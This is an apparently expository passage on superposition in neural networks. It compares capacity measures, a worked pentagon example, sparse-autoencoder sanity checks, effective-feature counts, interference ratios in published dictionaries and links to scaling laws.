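The capacities of all the features add up to at most N, but this does not limit how many features a nonlinear decoder can read. For example, a million features on 6,400 neurons have an average capacity of at most 0.0064, yet with suitable random patterns, threshold units can detect any five of them at once.

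Capacity also ignores the sign of the overlap between two features, which can determine whether a decoder can tell them apart. Two features on one neuron each have a capacity of 1/2 whether their patterns are opposite or identical. If the patterns are opposite, ReLUs can read both features nearly perfectly when they are rare, but if the patterns are identical, no decoder can tell which feature is active.

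Scherlis and colleagues also worked out how a network should allocate capacity among features, using a toy model whose neurons square their inputs. At the optimum, a small increase in capacity reduces the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. Sharing helps only if the features' kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values account for most of the variance, exceeds 3, its value for a normal distribution. Features that are either zero or spread evenly around zero meet this condition if they are active less than 60 per cent of the time. If they are active 9 per cent of the time, those above a certain importance get a whole dimension each, those below about a tenth of that importance get no capacity, and the rest share dimensions.

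In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, equally important features tended to settle at particular capacities, such as 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5. Each value corresponds to a regular shape. For example, four features in three dimensions form a tetrahedron and have a capacity of 3/4 each, and three features in a plane form a triangle and have a capacity of 2/3 each. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are partly peculiar to their model. The squaring network supports this, because its features form one large group instead of many small shapes.

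### Measuring a pentagon

The pentagon has five patterns of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart in two dimensions. Each pattern has an overlap of cos 72° ≈ 0.309 with its two neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.809 with the other two. The squared overlaps, including the pattern's overlap with itself, add up to

1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5,

so each feature has a capacity of 1/2.5 = 0.4. The five capacities add up to 2, which uses the whole budget.

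Other measures answer different questions about the same five patterns. The simplest is the number of features per dimension, 5/2 = 2.5, which doesn't depend on where the patterns point. The Welch bound gives the smallest value that the largest overlap could have,

√((M − N)/(N(M − 1))) = √(3/8) ≈ 0.61.

The pentagon's largest overlap is 0.81. No other arrangement of five directions in a plane has a smaller one, because among any five lines through a point in the plane, at least two are 36 degrees apart or less.

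Shi and colleagues propose a measure, the packing degree, that takes the decoder into account. It is the number of overlapping features that a given kind of decoder can recover to a given accuracy, divided by N. Suppose the five features are on or off, each is on 1 per cent of the time, and the decoder must explain at least 90 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear decoders explain only 40 per cent, so the packing degree for linear decoders is 0. A ReLU decoder can subtract 0.309 from the weighted sum, set negative results to zero and divide by 0.691. Its output is exactly right whenever at most one feature is on, and it explains about 97 per cent of the variance. The packing degree for ReLU decoders is therefore 2.5.

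Shi and colleagues put the maximum number of bits that N neurons can hold at N·log2(1 + 2R/δ), where each neuron's activity lies between −R and R and is accurate to δ. Combinations of the five features give the two neurons activities between about −1.62 and 1.62, so R is about 1.62.

| Measure | Value for the pentagon |
|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 2.5 |
| Total capacity | 2 |
| Largest overlap | 0.81 (Welch bound 0.61) |
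| Packing degree, linear readouts | 0 |
| Packing degree, ReLU readouts | 2.5 |
| Information, activities accurate to 0.1 | At most 10 bits |
| Information, activities accurate to 1 | At most 4 bits |

An unrestricted decoder can do better still. Only two of the 32 on/off combinations, all five features on and all five off, produce the same activity. Even if each feature is on half the time, the decoder can explain about 94 per cent of the variance. But some combinations produce activities only 0.38 apart, so the neurons have to be fairly precise. If they are accurate only to the nearest whole number, they can carry only about 4 bits, and specifying any combination of five features takes 5.

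A layer's capacity therefore means little without a specified decoder, accuracy and distribution of inputs. Researchers know all of these in a toy model, as well as the patterns, but in a language model they first have to find the features.

### Estimating features with sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It approximates each activity vector a as a weighted sum of directions,

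a ≈ z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + z_D·d_D,

in which most of the strengths z are zero. A layer of ReLU or similar units computes the strengths from a. Training adjusts those units and the directions so as to make the squared error small while keeping the strengths sparse, either by penalising their total or by allowing only a limited number to be nonzero. The D directions form a dictionary. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each entry and try to say what the entry stands for, such as legal language or DNA sequences.

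Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with 73,728 entries on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. They chose 32 entries for each of the 2,304 dimensions in the layer they studied, and choosing 64 would have given them 147,456. When a laboratory reports extracting millions of features from a model, that number also depends on the dictionary size it chose.

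Counting only the entries that become active doesn't solve the problem, because a larger dictionary can split one feature into several, such as by replacing an entry for dogs with entries for different breeds. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compare this to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. The dictionary alone can't show whether the breeds are real features that the smaller dictionary missed or pieces of a single feature that the network uses as a unit.

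Dictionaries can also miss features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 entries, one for each direction. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all for common features. The fourth, called TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active entries on each input, recovered 43 per cent.

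Unexplained variance is therefore a poor guide to how many features a dictionary is missing. In this test, 29 per cent of the variance was unexplained, but most of the dictionaries lacked more than 90 per cent of the features. On Gemma, the fully trained dictionaries left about 15 per cent of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows how many rare features it contains.

However, the artificial test may be harder than the real problem. By the counting bound, 100 on/off neurons have enough states for only 274 features if up to 20 can be active at once. The test neurons could take any value, so this bound did not apply to them, but the features were very crowded. In a simpler version of the test, where all the features were equally common, TopK still recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while the other three recovered almost none.

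### Dictionaries that barely learn

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the scores that researchers use to judge dictionaries depend on having found the right directions. They trained sparse autoencoders with some parameters frozen at random values or kept close to them. In one version the directions could not change, and in another each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

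| Test on language-model activity | Constrained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of entries | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one property of the output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If dictionaries with nearly random directions score this well, a good score is weak evidence that a fully trained dictionary has found the network's own features. An interpretable entry shows only that its activity follows some pattern in the text, and a language model's activity follows such patterns along almost any direction.

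The directions in the second version are less constrained than "nearly random" suggests. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the constraint leaves plenty of room for learning. The results show that the usual tests cannot distinguish accurate directions from rough ones, but not that the directions are irrelevant.

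### Effective features per neuron

Bereska and colleagues tried to get a more stable number out of a dictionary by weighting each entry by its use. They first calculate each entry's share s_i of the total strength over many inputs. The effective number of features is then

F = e^H, where H = −Σ s_i·ln s_i.

Five equally used entries give F = 5. If one entry accounts for half of the total and the other four for an eighth each, F is 4. Rarely used entries therefore add little to F. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, and a value above 1 is supposed to mean that the network represents more features than it could without interference.

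In toy models with 20 features and five neurons, estimates of the number of features, F, from sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with estimates from the network's own weights. Bereska and colleagues also tested networks that reverse or sort short sequences, and gradually reduced the number of dimensions. F stayed at or below the number of dimensions until the networks stopped working, so the measure found no superposition in them before that point. They suggest that the features in these tasks are active too often to share dimensions.

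Splitting remains a problem. In a network with 64 hidden neurons, F levelled off as the dictionary grew, but only when the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing up to the largest dictionary tested, which had 16 entries per neuron.

Bereska and colleagues used existing dictionaries to estimate the number of effective features in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The number was highest in an early layer, which they label MLP 1. They give two figures for that layer, 10,000 effective features (20 per neuron) and 5,600 (which would be about 11 per neuron on the same basis). Both are well below the roughly 21,000 dictionary entries active in the layer.

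Even the lower figure does not establish that the layer holds 5,600 features, because F is better understood as a measure of how widely a dictionary spreads its activity. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. That is true if there are F equally used features that combine freely and linear readouts must recover them. But if only one feature is active at a time, about log2(F) on/off neurons are enough to represent F features.

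Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks under identical settings. In such comparisons, dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off, reduced F by up to half, although it is known to make neurons respond to more features. F probably fell because each feature needs backup neurons, which leaves room for fewer features.

### Overlap in released dictionaries

Another approach is to measure how much the directions interfere. If each readout gives 1 for its own feature, the average squared interference from another feature cannot be lower than the square of the Welch bound. Borobia and colleagues calculated the interference in real codes under the best possible linear readouts and divided it by this minimum, so a ratio of 1 is ideal. Random directions, which involve no learning, had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005, so a ratio near 1 does not show that a network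 has learned an efficient arrangement.

Even a code that reaches the interference floor exactly can be useless. In an example from Borobia and colleagues, every neuron has several features with identical patterns, so no decoder can tell those features apart.

They then measured 24 published sparse-autoencoder dictionaries and 16 published weight matrices from a language model. The ratios ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018, and all 40 were higher than those of random directions of the same size. The ratio varied considerably with depth within the model. The dictionary for layer 17 of the language model Qwen3-8B had the highest ratio, while the one for its last layer had only 1.0178. Dictionary size made little difference. On one layer of another model, the ratio stayed between 1.067 and 1.075 as the dictionary grew from about 5 to 85 entries per dimension.

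Scherlis and colleagues suggest a second version of capacity, based on the best linear readout of a feature instead of the feature's own pattern. If the patterns span all N dimensions, these capacities add up to exactly N. Borobia and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "leverage", and prove that the ratio is 1 only if every feature has an equal share of this total. The published dictionaries have ratios above 1 because their features have unequal shares.

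Borobia and colleagues tested whether the unevenness comes from the model or from the sparse autoencoder by comparing two sets of dictionaries that EleutherAI, a research group, had trained in the same way. One set came from the language model SmolLM2-135M and the other from a copy of it with random weights. The dictionaries for the random copy had ratios of 1.0038 to 1.0065, and the trained model had a higher ratio in all ten layers. The unevenness therefore reflects something the model had learned, at least in this one pair.

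In the same comparison, the dictionaries from the trained model and those from the random model, which had learned nothing, all had 64 times as many directions as the layer had dimensions. The number of directions therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned anything, although their geometry can distinguish a trained model from a random one.

### Superposition and scaling laws

As language models get larger, their prediction error, or loss, falls along a fairly regular curve called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition helps explain this curve. They used a version of the toy model in which some features are more common than others, and controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting how strongly training pulled the patterns towards zero or towards length 1.

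With little superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and the loss came from those it left out. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.2, theory predicts that the loss falls roughly as 1/N^0.2, so doubling the number of neurons reduces it by only 13 per cent. With strong superposition, the network represented all the features, and the loss came from overlaps between their directions. The average squared overlap of evenly spread directions is about 1/N, so doubling the neurons halved the loss. The loss followed this pattern for many frequency distributions, though not for very steep ones.

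Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature and took its pattern from the output layer, which gives every possible next token a score. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/N, as the toy model predicts. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as 1/N^α with α = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width reduces it by about 47 per cent.

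The overlaps are weak evidence, since random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/N. The exponent is more interesting, but wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers in between must contribute to the loss. They have to assume that this contribution falls at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fit supports the idea without identifying the mechanism. They suggest testing next whether changes in interference predict changes in loss.

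The output layer has one advantage over a sparse autoencoder because its number of features is known. These models distinguish more than 50,000 tokens with at most a few thousand dimensions, so they have more output patterns than neurons. But only one token comes next, and in this winner-takes-all case even two neurons could be enough if they were sufficiently precise. The token count is therefore little evidence of how many features a layer can represent at once.

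### Features in use and directions that fit

To show that a network uses more than N features in a layer of N neurons, researchers have to identify more than N features and show that the network can distinguish them when several may be active. The toy models meet this standard because the researchers choose the features and can measure how well the network reconstructs each one. The 50-neuron network that computes 100 functions also meets it, where moving one feature's activity to another feature's neurons changed the output as predicted. All of these networks are small and use artificial data.

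Most of the evidence from language models shows only that a layer's activation space has room for many directions. A large dictionary can reconstruct most of a layer's activity, and low overlap between the directions means they would interfere little if the network used them. Neither result depends on what later layers compute, so neither establishes that those layers use the dictionary's entries as separate features.

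Researchers often edit the activity along a dictionary direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the direction matters, but finding many such directions does not show that the network has many features. In a layer of 100 neurons, every edit is a combination of the same 100 basic changes, one for each neuron. If later layers respond roughly in proportion to small edits, the effects of 1,000 different edits are also combinations of 100 basic effects, so a network with only 100 features could produce all of them.

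Stronger evidence would have to come from the network's nonlinear steps. If a later unit responds when one feature is present, but not when several others together produce a smaller amount of interference in the same direction, the network distinguishes that feature from the combination of the others. Researchers would have to find this for more than N features in the same layer, using inputs where several of them are active at once.
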